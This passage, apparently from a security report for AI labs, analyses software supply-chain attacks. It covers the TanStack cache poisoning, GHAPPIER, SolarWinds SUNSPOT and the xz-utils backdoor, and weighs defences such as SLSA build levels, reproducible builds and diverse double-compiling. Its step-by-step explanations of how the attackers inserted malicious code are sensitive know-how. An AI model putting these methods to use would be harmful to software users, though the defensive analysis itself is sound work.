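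Each malicious package listed a dependency by commit hash at an address inside TanStack's genuine repository, but the commit was in a fork. GitHub serves commits from any fork in a repository's network under the address of every repository in that network, so the attacker did not need write access to TanStack's repository to do this. A commit hash under a trusted repository's name therefore does not show that the project accepted the commit. A verifier also has to check that the commit is in the history of a protected branch.

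An outside researcher reported the packages at about 19:50. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases, and it credits luck for the early discovery, since the malware broke the tests and made the failure easy to notice. The maintainers couldn't remove most of the bad versions themselves, because npm's rules don't allow it when other packages depend on them. They had to mark the versions as deprecated and wait for npm to withdraw them.

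### What the provenance got right

The provenance on the malicious packages pointed to the maintainers' real code, where the latest change was a small CSS fix.

But the malicious packages did not come from that code. The attacker's files had added router_init.js, a script of about 2.3 megabytes that the source did not contain. SLSA calls the attestations accurate, and they do accurately describe the job that produced the signature. Premise 3, however, uses them as evidence that the listed source produced the package, and they were misleading on that point.

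A stricter verification policy would not have helped, because the packages would have passed even a check that required provenance from exactly this repository, workflow and branch. SLSA's maintainers point out that both release runs failed, yet npm received packages from them. Standard verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded, but a monitor could raise an alarm within minutes when a failed run publishes something. Such an alarm is easy to add and worth having, but it depends on the attacker's carelessness, since malware that did not disturb the tests would have come from a run marked as successful.

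Attackers used the method again in August 2026. They published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool for JavaScript developers, and all ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

### Build levels 1 to 3

SLSA's maintainers said the TanStack packages' attestations were cryptographically valid but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build Level 2. They were responding to several press reports that described the packages as carrying "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". That would be alarming because Level 3, the highest build level in the current specification, is meant to prevent tampering during a build.

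SLSA's *Build* defines the levels by what the build platform does and how hard it is to forge its records:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection | Effort needed to forge provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | Provenance exists and describes how the package came about; it may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit | Trivial |
| Build Level 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance, and users validate it | Tampering after the build | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
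| Build Level 3 | The platform also keeps builds apart and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build | Exploiting a vulnerability, which is beyond most adversaries |

With Level 2, an attacker who registers a package under a name that a company uses internally cannot produce provenance from that company's repository, so a user who checks the provenance will reject the package. Level 2 also deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired, because they would have to attack the system openly. It does not stop one build from affecting another or keep signing credentials out of reach of the build steps.

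Level 3 adds both protections under the heading of isolation. As SLSA's maintainers summarise the requirements, a platform must make it impossible for a build to:

- put false entries into a cache that another build uses;
- get at the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance;
- persist into, or otherwise influence, the environment of a later build.

The rules apply even between two builds of the same project, which is the relevant case for TanStack. SLSA's guidance on assessing platforms allows a build to change its own environment arbitrarily, as long as the changes stay within that environment.

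SLSA's documents differ on what Level 2 requires. A working draft of *Threats & mitigations* treats provenance generated on an attacker-controlled machine as a problem that Level 2 solves, because the platform's control plane should generate the provenance. But SLSA's reply on TanStack describes Level 2 builders as generating provenance within the build's own trust context. If a lab's supplier advertises Level 2, the lab should ask where the platform generates the provenance and which processes can reach the signing identity.

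### Whether Level 3 would have stopped the TanStack attack

SLSA's maintainers are right that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this route. On such a platform, the job that ran the stranger's pull request could not have saved a cache entry for the release job to use, so the attacker's files would not have reached the release.

To isolate a cache, the draft threat analysis recommends deriving each item's key from everything that went into the item, including tools and settings. This alone would not have protected TanStack, because the hostile job could write anything under any key it could predict. The draft therefore also requires that either only the control plane can write to the cache or each entry has its own Level 3 provenance.

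Isolating the signing identity would have helped less than isolating the cache, which would have kept this attacker out of the build altogether. Without the token, the attacker would have been limited to the output of one build, but the poisoned files could still have changed the packages that the release job was preparing, just as malware can alter an image before a separate signing service signs it. The failed tests would have stopped the job from publishing those packages, but a payload that passed the tests would have gone out under TanStack's name.

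Attackers still have two routes at Level 3. Careless use of pull_request_target is outside SLSA's scope, and an attacker who can run code in a project's security context can look for other things to steal, such as publishing credentials. The platform also doesn't have to block malicious inputs that a build requests. Level 3 only ensures that "a well-intentioned build runs securely", and SLSA counts an outside influence as legitimate if the build itself requested it. For example, OpenAI's signing workflow requested and ran a malicious Axios release. A Level 3 platform would have fetched the release as instructed, run it and issued accurate provenance for the output.

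Reaching Level 3 on GitHub also changes whom a user has to trust. SLSA's maintainers write that at Level 2 the user trusts each developer who can influence the pipeline. GitHub's current path to Level 3 requires developers to call a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing their own. Fewer people can then interfere with a build, but whoever controls the shared workflow can interfere with every build that uses it. The maintainers write that "the trust root moves rather than disappears". Some of the old problems also remain. If the shared workflow restored packages from a cache that ordinary jobs could write to, it would probably restore poisoned ones too.

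### GHAPPIER and the honest builder

In September 2026, an attack on a small npm package, dforge-mcp, produced another malicious release with valid provenance. Unlike in the TanStack attack, the builder worked as intended. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the findings of the security company CloudSEK, which named the malware GHAPPIER.

The attacker controlled a maintainer's account and could push directly to the main branch. On 9 September the attacker edited three lines so that any push would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without human involvement. GitHub then built the malicious source and npm accepted the result. The first release broke the package's installation. The second worked and remained the latest version for about 35 minutes.

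Here the provenance listed the attacker's commit, so anyone who opened it could have seen the malicious change, whereas the TanStack provenance pointed to harmless code. Premise 3 held because the builder produced the released bytes from the stated source and added nothing. Premise 4 failed because the source contained a change that had not gone through any approval process. Build Level 3 would not have stopped this attack, but two-party review could have.

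Trusted publishing removes the stored npm key, but it lets anyone who can edit the workflow publish. If the repository doesn't require review, anyone who can push code can also release it. CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes the conditions that start a release workflow. In this case, the alert would have come 14 minutes before the workflow could publish. A lab whose builder signs images automatically has the same weakness if one engineer can edit the build script without review.

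GHAPPIER also ran only when a user started the program. The common precaution of blocking scripts during package installation therefore does not stop it.

### When the intruder controls the build platform

On SolarWinds, SLSA's specification claims only that higher build levels make it harder for an attacker to forge provenance and gain persistence.

The draft threat analysis describes a hypothetical attack that closely resembles SUNSPOT. A platform runs all of a project's builds on one machine under one user account. An attacker starts a malicious build, which waits for a normal build and swaps its source files. The normal build then compiles the attacker's code, while its provenance lists the genuine source. The remedy is to run each build in a separate virtual machine, which Level 3 in effect requires. In another example, an attacker replaces a build tool on a machine that later builds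 reuse. The remedy is to start every build from a clean machine image.

Either measure would have defeated SUNSPOT in the form that CrowdStrike found. A new machine for each build would have had no scheduled task left over from the previous build, and a program in a different virtual machine could not have read MsBuild's memory or replaced its files. Level 3 would have forced the intruders to find another way in.

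Unlike the attacker in the hypothetical, however, the intruders were not tenants of the platform. A tenant is a customer or project that submits builds and controls only its own build steps. SUNSPOT ran on the server itself, started at boot and could give itself debugging privileges. Intruders with that much control could have tried to alter the image that the clean machines start from, or the control plane that creates them. Level 3 separates tenants from one another and from the control plane. Its protection depends on the control plane not being compromised, because an attacker who takes it over controls both the isolation rules and the signing key.

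On balance, Level 3 would have stopped the tool the intruders used, but they might have found another way to tamper with the build, since they had spent months inside the company and tested their method on a real release. SLSA defines Level 3 as protecting against most adversaries, and a foreign intelligence service is the obvious candidate for an exception.

The maintainers of SLSA know about this gap. A draft for a new Build Environment track describes hosted build platforms as "an attractive target for supply chain attackers" because of their privileged access to artifacts and signing. The draft threat analysis proposes protections that are not part of the current version 1.2. The platform would verify the provenance of the machine image before using it. At the next level, a security chip would record what the machine loaded at startup, and the control plane would check that record, along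 with proof that remote access was off, before scheduling a build. At the top level, builds would run in a trusted execution environment, a feature of some processors that protects a virtual machine's memory even from the administrators of the host computer.

These measures would protect builds from a corrupt cloud administrator or a tampered image, but not from a corrupt control plane, since the control plane performs the checks. They would also require a verifier to trust the processor's manufacturer.

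There is a good economic argument for accepting some such list. SLSA recommends trusting a small number of platforms and automatically verifying the many artifacts they produce. A security engineer examines each platform once, in depth, and every cluster can then accept its signed records without checking each build. An organisation with hundreds of teams could hardly inspect every team's build server, and a shared platform gets far more scrutiny than a neglected one.

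When all releases come from one build system, a single intrusion can compromise all of them. SolarWinds' customers received the backdoor because intruders had entered the system that built the company's releases. SolarWinds has since redesigned its process so that it no longer relies on a single build. An AI lab that builds all its images on one platform takes on a similar risk. Part of a build may also run on another machine without anyone noticing, because SLSA does not forbid a Level 3 build from calling a self-hosted machine outside the platform's trust boundary. A lab might do this to compile code for unusual hardware. The provenance would still come from the Level 3 platform, even though nobody had assessed the machine that did some of the work.

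An assessment also describes the platform only as it was on the day the engineer assessed it. If an attacker breaks in a month later, the platform's key stays on the approved list until somebody removes it.

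## Independent rebuilding as a check on the builder

Independent rebuilding tests what a build platform produces, so it can expose a break-in that happens after the platform was assessed. A second builder on separate infrastructure builds the same source, and the lab compares the two digests. If an intruder has tampered with one builder, as SUNSPOT's operators did at SolarWinds, the digests will differ, even if nobody knows how the intruder got in.

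For the researcher's data-loading image, it might work like this:

1. The lab's main builder makes the image and records what went into it: the commit, the base image (the ready-made image to which the build adds files), the tools, and the version and hash of every dependency.
2. A second builder, with its own machines, administrators and signing identity, fetches the same inputs and runs the same steps.
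3. Each builder signs the digest of its own output.
4. The cluster starts the image only if it finds both signatures on the same digest. Two admission policies, one for each builder, can enforce this.

Independent rebuilding tests premise 3 directly. A clean rebuild of TanStack's packages would have lacked the attacker's script, so the digests would not have matched. But the second builder has to fetch its own inputs. If it had restored packages from TanStack's poisoned cache, it would probably have produced the same malicious files.

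If the digests match, either both builders compiled the source faithfully or both made the same change. Differing digests are harder to interpret, because two builds of the same source often differ even without tampering.

### Making two builds match

Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source, environment and instructions can recreate the output bit for bit. Most of the difficulty is in getting the same environment.

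| What differs | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | An archive stores the time at which the build created each file | Give every build the same fixed time, usually that of the commit |
| File order | A tool packs files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the files first |
| Build path | A compiler writes the name of its working directory into the program | Always build in a directory with the same name |
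| Tool versions | A newer compiler generates different machine code | Record the exact version and reuse it |
| Dependencies | An instruction to install a package fetches whichever release is newest that day | Record exact versions and hashes |
| Leftovers | Logs and download caches stay in the image | Delete them during the build |

Levsen's slide of common causes of build differences lists "timestamps" six times, then "build paths" twice, then "all the rest". To help developers find such problems, Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that coordinates this work across many software distributions, maintains disorderfs, a file system that deliberately behaves unpredictably to expose builds that depend on file order.

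Debian, a Linux distribution that serves as the base of many container images, has worked on reproducibility for more than ten years. Its service reproduce.debian.net recreates the recorded build environment of each package Debian distributes and rebuilds the package. In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2% of packages compiled for ordinary 64-bit PCs matched in forky, the release in preparation, and 95.6% in trixie, the current stable release. The rate for trixie's security updates was only 82.7%, though that figure covers few packages. Reproducible Builds also runs a harsher test that deliberately varies the conditions between builds, and 95.4% of forky's packages match in that test.

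Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that since 9 May, Debian's software has kept new packages out of the next release if nobody can reproduce them. It has also blocked updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older unreproducible packages can stay for now.

Container images in general are much less reproducible. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories with a Dockerfile, the recipe from which Docker builds an image, and could build images from 1,123 of them. Solarin built each of these twice with the same tools on the same platform, and only 30 recipes (2.7%) gave identical images. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 match, but 78.7% still differed. Of the differing pairs that Solarin examined, 43% had different system logs, 37% had different caches or databases, and 20% had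 different compiled files.

The test was lenient because a real rebuilder works on another machine, often on another day. But most of these developers had no reason to care whether their images matched, and some fixes take only a line or two. The low rate mainly shows that a lab cannot expect reproducible images unless it sets out to make them.

### Images with GPU libraries

A typical training image contains Python packages, a machine-learning framework such as PyTorch, and GPU computing libraries. Each is harder to rebuild than a Debian package.

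Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, studied recent releases of popular Python packages with two rebuilding tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild. They first excluded 1,731 of 12,180 releases because these contained compiled components, which neither tool builds. Extensions written in C++, Rust or CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, must be rebuilt with exactly the same compilers and libraries to produce identical files. The study therefore left out the kind of package that does most of the computation in a training image.

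Even among the remaining 10,449 releases, Macaron could rebuild 68.0%, and only 15.4% of those rebuilds matched the published package byte for byte. OSS Rebuild could rebuild 56.5%, and only 19.1% of those matched.

Many of the mismatches were trivial, such as a different version number for the packaging tool. Dietrich and White wrote a program, daleq4py, that removes such differences before comparing. Among rebuilds whose Python source matched the published package, it accepted 60.2% of Macaron's and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's as equivalent. This makes rebuilding more useful, but unlike comparing digests, it requires someone to decide which differences are harmless. For example, daleq4py ignores comments in Python code, which is safe only if no code in the package reads its own source file.

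An outside rebuilder also has to find the right source. When Oracle's Macaron rebuilt version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a testing tool, it used the commit named in the package's provenance. That commit had started the release workflow, but a later commit changed the version number, so the rebuild came out as version 1.5.1. Oracle has since fixed this. A lab that rebuilds its own images has an easier task because it can record the exact source at build time.

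However careful its engineering, a lab cannot independently rebuild some important GPU libraries, such as NVIDIA's cuDNN library for neural networks, because NVIDIA distributes them only in compiled form. The lab can check that it has the bytes NVIDIA published (premise 1), but not that NVIDIA's builder compiled the source faithfully.

Neither study measured GPU images as a group, so their results can't be used to estimate a percentage for these images. One of Solarin's examples is a Dockerfile that starts from an NVIDIA CUDA image, upgrades every system package to the latest version, and then installs compilers and Python tools without specifying versions. A rebuild a month later would probably contain different software.

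*Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) describes a weaker standard, functional equivalence, under which two images match if they contain the same components at the same versions. This standard helps researchers repeat experiments, but it is a poor test for tampering because an intruder can alter a library without changing its version number.

A lab can still rebuild just part of an image. Each layer of a Docker image has its own digest, so the lab could put the GPU libraries in a base image that it rarely changes and pin that image by digest. Two builders could then independently rebuild the much smaller layers that contain the lab's own code and change daily. An attacker who altered the base image before the lab pinned it would escape this check.

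Labs should also do the rebuild promptly. Reproducible Builds summarises a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of Android apps, in which only 83% of 18,904 app versions that had once been reproducible would still build. Most of the failures were due to dependencies that had disappeared. A lab checking two-year-old images after a break-in might also find that some no longer build.

### Parallel builds at SolarWinds and elsewhere

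In 2022, SolarWinds announced a "parallel build" system designed around comparing builds. SolarWinds' *setting the new standard in secure software development* explains the design. The system creates build resources for one task and destroys them afterwards. The company made compilation deterministic for all its products, since comparing builds is pointless otherwise. Every step produces a signed record, which the company verifies before a release.

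The work runs in three environments. The standard environment logs and signs each build step. Every job then goes to a validation environment, which has no internet connection and is open to only a few staff. A security environment scans the product.

SolarWinds's documents differ slightly on the number of builds. A press release describes parallel builds in three isolated environments, but according to the longer account, the third environment is for scanning. Two builds would be enough to expose a tool like SUNSPOT that had tampered with one of them. However, customers cannot repeat the comparison because Orion's source is not public, so they have to trust the result.

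DevGuard, a security project that publishes container images, has a design closer to what an AI lab would need. According to its developers' paper, summarised in Reproducible Builds (2026), DevGuard builds each image from fixed source revisions with Nix, a package manager designed for repeatable builds. It does this on both GitHub and a German government platform, compares the digests, and signs the images with Sigstore. The developers argue that matching digests protect against build tampering better than provenance alone. The TanStack attack supports their argument, because the malicious packages had valid provenance.

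Users can also enforce the comparison themselves. The project's repro-threshold tool, demonstrated in June 2026, intercepts each package that a Debian computer downloads. It requests signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders and blocks the installation unless enough of them have reproduced the package and all its dependencies. In the same month, a developer found that every package in the container image of Debian's development version was reproducible. A lab could already start from a base image that outsiders have checked, though it would have to add the GPU libraries itself.

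There are still few rebuilders. Levsen counted five or six for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora, and they all run the same program, rebuilderd. He asked more people to set up rebuilders, because otherwise users would have to put all their trust in him.

### Three builders and a shared cause

Suppose a lab has three builders and an attacker controls each with probability 0.02. These numbers are only for illustration. If the three break-ins are independent, the probability that the attacker controls all of them is

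0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008

or one in 125,000. Now suppose the builders also have something in common, such as a base image, an administrator or a compiler, and that an attacker controls it with probability 0.005. Whoever controls it controls every builder. The probability becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000008 ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200, which is more than 600 times higher. The effect of adding builders then looks like this:

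| Builders | Attacker controls all, no shared cause | Attacker controls all, shared cause of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0249 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0054 |
| 3 | 0.000008 | 0.0050 |

When a shared cause can compromise every builder, a second builder is worth having, but a third adds almost nothing, and no number of builders will bring the risk below 0.005. If the lab kept two builders and reduced the shared risk to 0.001, the total risk would be about 0.0014. Giving the second builder different administrators and a different base image would therefore reduce the risk more than adding a third.

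A lab might accept an image if any two of three results match, so that one broken builder does not stop all work. An attacker then needs to control only two builders, and the probability of controlling enough builders without a shared cause rises from 0.000008 to about 0.0012.

All these figures overstate the chance of an undetected attack, because the compromised builders must also produce the same malicious output. Two unrelated intruders would almost certainly insert different code. Even a single intruder who controlled all three builders would have to alter the same builds in the same way. SUNSPOT skipped any build in which its hash checks failed, and one skipped build among three would have exposed the tampering in the others. A poisoned base image needs no such coordination, since it puts the same bytes into every build. The first column of the table is therefore probably too pessimistic,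 but the probability of a shared cause should not be reduced.

Independence between builders is also harder to achieve than it seems. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which different people wrote programs to the same specification. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely than chance to fail on it too. Builders that run the same operating system share its security flaws, so one exploit may work on all of them.

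Reproducible builds tend to expose builders to the same source of compromise. The builders' digests usually match only if they use the same compiler version, and in practice they download the same compiled copy of it.

### Ken Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how much damage a bad compiler can do. His argument depends on the C compiler itself being written in C, so that each version compiles the next.

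Thompson starts with a harmless example. C programmers write "\v" for the vertical tab character. To add "\v" to the compiler, someone must first write in its source that "\v" means character number 11. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the 11 with "\v", because the new compiler translates "\v" to 11. The number is then only in the compiled program.

The attack hides malicious code in the same way:

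1. Thompson changes the compiler's source so that, when it compiles Unix's login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. He adds a second change. When the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. He compiles this source once and installs the resulting compiler.
4. He restores the original source.

From then on, anyone who compiles the clean compiler source with the installed compiler gets another malicious compiler, and anyone who compiles the clean login program gets a version that accepts the secret password. Someone could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong. Wheeler reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed, and that the malicious compiler never left the company.

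Independent rebuilding does not help if every builder uses this compiler, because all of them would produce the same malicious login program from clean source, and the digests would match.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's answer brings in a second, unrelated compiler. Compiling the login program with it and comparing the results would not work, because two honest compilers generate different machine code from the same source. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gets around this by compiling the compiler twice. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source and T the unrelated compiler, and let c(s, X) be the result of compiling s with X. In the simplest case, where A's makers built it by compiling s with an earlier build of the same source, the steps are:

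1. Check that c(s, A) is identical to A. This shows that the build is repeatable, but Thompson's compiler would pass.
2. Compute B = c(s, T). B will have different bytes from A, because T generates different machine code.
3. Compute C = c(s, B).
4. Compare C with A bit for bit.

If A is a faithful build of s, A and B are two translations of the same program. They differ as files but should behave identically, so compiling s with either should give the same output. Compiling s with A gives A, and compiling it with B gives C, so C should equal A. If A contains a hidden change, C will lack it because A was not used to make C, and the comparison will fail.

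The method depends on several assumptions:

- Neither T nor the systems that run the test contain hidden code that affects this particular compilation. T may be malicious in other ways.
- T interprets the features of C that appear in s in the same way as A does.
- Settings and libraries that affect the output are the same as in the original build.
- The compiler described by s always gives the same output for the same input.

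If any of the last three fails, the test would normally produce a false alarm. The first one matters most for security, and Wheeler suggests ways to make it more plausible, such as choosing a T that is much older than A or running the test on a different kind of processor. Compiling everything with T would avoid the test, but an attacker would then have to corrupt only T, rather than both A and T.

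Wheeler formally proved that, if the assumptions hold, a match implies that A corresponds to its source. He also ran the test on real compilers, including GCC, which compiles much of the world's Linux software, and it detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

Wheeler proposes that trusted organisations run the test and publish the digests of compilers that pass, so a lab would not have to run it itself. But the test requires the compiler's source, so only NVIDIA or an auditor with access to that source could apply it to the closed parts of NVIDIA's GPU compiler.

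Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which someone adds malicious code to one version of the compiler's source and removes it from the next. If the bad version compiled the good one, the malicious behaviour can survive in the new binary, and anyone who reads only the latest source will miss it. Defenders can repeat the test on every release or review every change to the source in between.

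### Faithful copies of malicious source

A successful rebuild shows that the output matches the source, so malicious source passes as easily as any other. Levsen makes the same point about insecure software, which remains insecure even if its build is reproducible. In the GHAPPIER attack, a second builder starting from the attacker's commit would have produced the same malicious package as the first.

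The same is true of dependencies. If a lab's lockfile had listed the malicious Axios release, every builder would have put it into the image, because builders must all use the same recorded versions for their digests to match. The digests would differ only if the malware behaved differently from one build to the next.

Independent builders can also produce matching but malicious binaries if they all start from the same compromised source. Many projects publish a release archive that differs from their repository, and a rebuilder has to choose which to treat as the source. In the xz-utils case, a distribution that rebuilt the package from the official release archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

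## Malicious maintainers: the xz-utils backdoor

One of xz-utils' two maintainers, known only as "Jia Tan", put the backdoor in the project's official release archives. The project's compression library, liblzma, is part of nearly every Linux system. Jia Tan had the right to publish new versions and signed the malicious ones, so the attack didn't require stealing a key or breaking into a builder. The only one of the five premises that failed was the fifth, that the approved changes are harmless.

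### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained xz-utils since 2009, largely alone. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs how he came to share control, using the project's commits, GitHub records and 307 mailing-list messages. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) covers the same events day by day.

Jia Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, added a small file of editor settings. The second fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. Cox finds nothing wrong with the patches that followed, even in retrospect.

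In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's work. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote in June. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that "this is an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later someone using the name Dennis Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. By the end of June, Collin called Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer already.

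Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the e-mail addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. *Closing the Chain* (2025), a comparison of three large supply-chain incidents, also treats the two as suspected sock puppets, fake accounts run by one person or group to simulate support. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts.

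By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan was merging changes directly into the repository. A co-maintainer could add code without anyone else's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). Przymus and Durieux date Jia Tan's first release to December 2022, while Cox dates it to March 2023.

Jia Tan then took over more and more of the project's routine work. Most of the lines the account changed were in documentation and translations, which few people read closely. In March 2023 Jia Tan became the xz-utils contact for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that tests open-source programs for bugs by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to a GitHub page.

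In July 2023, Jia Tan used the OSS-Fuzz role to ask Google to stop testing with a feature of xz-utils that the backdoor would later depend on. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bot labelled the request "ready to merge" because it came from a listed contact with a record of contributions. Google's reviewers approved it quickly, so Google's safeguard had relied on the same identity as the xz project's.

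Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits, all from 2024, in Jia Tan's nearly two and a half years of involvement. They doubt anybody could have reliably told Jia Tan from an enthusiastic honest contributor beforehand. They also expect language models to make this kind of credibility easier to gain, since translations and small fixes are easy to automate.

### A backdoor in two parts

When a C project's release archive differs from its repository, the reason is usually innocent. The maintainer generates some extra files, such as the script that adapts the build to each computer, and packs them in so that users do not need the tools that generate them. Jia Tan put one part of the backdoor in the repository and the other only in the archive:

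1. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several files to the repository's test folder. Two of them, one supposedly corrupt and one supposedly good, contained scripts and compiled malicious code in disguised form. A compression library needs odd files to test itself on, and the project's README had long explained that developers made many of them by hand, so that no source code for them existed.
2. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Its archive included build-to-host.m4, a common build file, with a few extra lines.
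3. When somebody built the package, those lines searched the source folder for a file containing a particular pattern of # signs and letters. They swapped a few characters to repair the "corrupt" test file, decompressed it and ran the script inside.
4. That script stopped unless it was running on 64-bit Intel-type Linux, with the usual GNU tools, as part of a Debian or RPM package build. (RPM is the package format of Red Hat and Fedora.)
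5. If the conditions held, the script changed the build so that it linked the malicious code into liblzma.

The altered build file searched for the test file by pattern, so it never mentioned it by name. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) prints the changes line by line. They include plausible comments and raise the version number from 3 to 30, presumably to make the file look like a newer edition.

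Collin (posting as Larhzu, 2024) confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the archives for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. He adds that the test files are harmless without the trigger code, which was never in the Git repository.

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to most Linux servers. OpenSSH does not itself use the compression library liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to tell systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when it is ready. The modified server does this through a library called libsystemd, which loaded liblzma into the server's process.

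The backdoor reached the login check through ifunc, a Linux feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function by running a small piece of code when a program starts. Someone using the name "Hans Jansen" had contributed ifunc support to liblzma in June 2023, as a way to speed up checksums, and Jia Tan had excluded the feature from Google's tests. The backdoor replaced that small piece of code with its own, which ran while the SSH server was still loading and could still change the table of function addresses. It redirected RSA_public_decrypt, which the server calls to check a login key, to its own function.

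Once the backdoor was in place, a client with the attacker's private key could hide a command in the certificate it sent, and the server would run the command without requiring a login. Everyone else logged in as usual. Nobody without the key could use the backdoor, even after finding it.

### Half a second

Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer who works at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on machines running Debian's development version were using a lot of processor time. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds before the backdoored library was installed and 0.807 seconds after. The backdoor spent much of the extra time reading through tables of function names. Freund first suspected Debian's package, then found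 that the official release itself contained the backdoor. He alerted Debian and the other distributions on 28 March and told the public the next day.

Others had come close to finding the backdoor after Valgrind errors began appearing in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Jia Tan committed a supposed fix, and a day later replaced the two test files with versions that actually stopped the errors. Jia Tan disguised the change as good security practice, writing in the commit message that the new files came from a fixed random seed "To better reproduce these files in the future".

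By the time Freund wrote, the code had travelled some way towards ordinary users:

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Debian adds 5.6.0 to unstable, its development version |
| 5 March | Debian adds it to testing, from which it makes its next stable release |
| 9 March | Jia Tan releases 5.6.1 |
| 25 March | "Hans Jansen" asks Debian to take 5.6.1, with support from other unknown accounts |
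| 27 March | Debian takes 5.6.1 |
| 28 March | Jia Tan asks Ubuntu to take it; Debian goes back to older code after Freund's warning |
| 29 March | Red Hat announces that the bad version was in Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta |

No stable release of a major distribution contained the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux argue that Jia Tan timed the attack for releases that Red Hat and Debian had planned for the following weeks. *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024) concludes that including the backdoor in stable branches could have put many users' systems at risk.

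On 5 March, for unrelated reasons, systemd's developers merged a change that stopped libsystemd from linking to liblzma. This would apparently have defeated the attack on SSH in any distribution that adopted it. Cox reports speculation that the attackers knew the change was coming and hurried. But Jia Tan's position could have been used for more than this backdoor. On 20 March, Collin proposed listing himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of the Linux kernel's xz code.

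Nobody has identified the person or group behind the account, according to Mastronardi (2026), in *Half a Second*, a book about the case.

### Testing the safeguards

Jia Tan hid the trigger in the archive, but could have committed it to the repository like any other change. An attacker who knew that distributions compared archives with repositories would have done that, so any evaluation of a safeguard has to consider both versions of the attack.

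| Safeguard | The attack as it happened | If Jia Tan had committed the trigger openly |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the release archive | Valid | Valid |
| Provenance for the distribution's package | Accurate, with the archive as source | Accurate |
| Rule that an automated workflow must build the archive from the repository | Keeps the altered file out | No effect |
| Comparison of archive with repository | Exposes the altered file, among innocent differences | No difference to find |
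| Two rebuilds from the archive | Match | Match |
| One rebuild from the archive, one from the repository | Differ, in a Debian or RPM build | Match |
| Approval by a second person | Not required by the project | Depends on the reviewer |

The signatures were useful only after the backdoor was discovered. Collin could tell users that Jia Tan had signed every archive Jia Tan created, and that Collin himself had created every archive signed by Collin. Anyone holding an old archive could then use its signature to tell which of them had created it.

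Provenance would have helped more if an automated workflow had produced the xz-utils archives. Jia Tan apparently made them by hand, as many C developers do. Lins and colleagues recommend moving this step from developers' computers to build pipelines, so that code in the repository determines what goes into the archive. The altered build file would then have had to be in the repository or in the workflow, where other people could see it. However, a maintainer can usually edit the workflow too, as the GHAPPIER attacker did.

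In the days after the disclosure, Debian's developers disagreed about whether comparing release archives with the Git repository would have helped. One wrote on Debian's mailing list (2024) that he routinely made this comparison and had assumed that others did too. He thought an automatic check might have spared Debian, because people who write commits expect to explain them and others are comfortable challenging a suspicious one. Another replied on the Debian list (2024) that most of the backdoor was already in a commit, inside the test files. Vincent Bernat, in the thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (Debian, 2024), expected that if Debian had built from Git, the attacker would have put the rest there too.

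Bernat's point is the stronger one when the attacker is this patient, but the check would still have made the attack riskier. Everyone who follows the project can see a strange script in a public repository, and they have longer to notice it than a file that first appears on release day. More developers also build and test from the repository than from the archive, as a reply to Bernat suggested, so errors like those Freund saw might have come up sooner.

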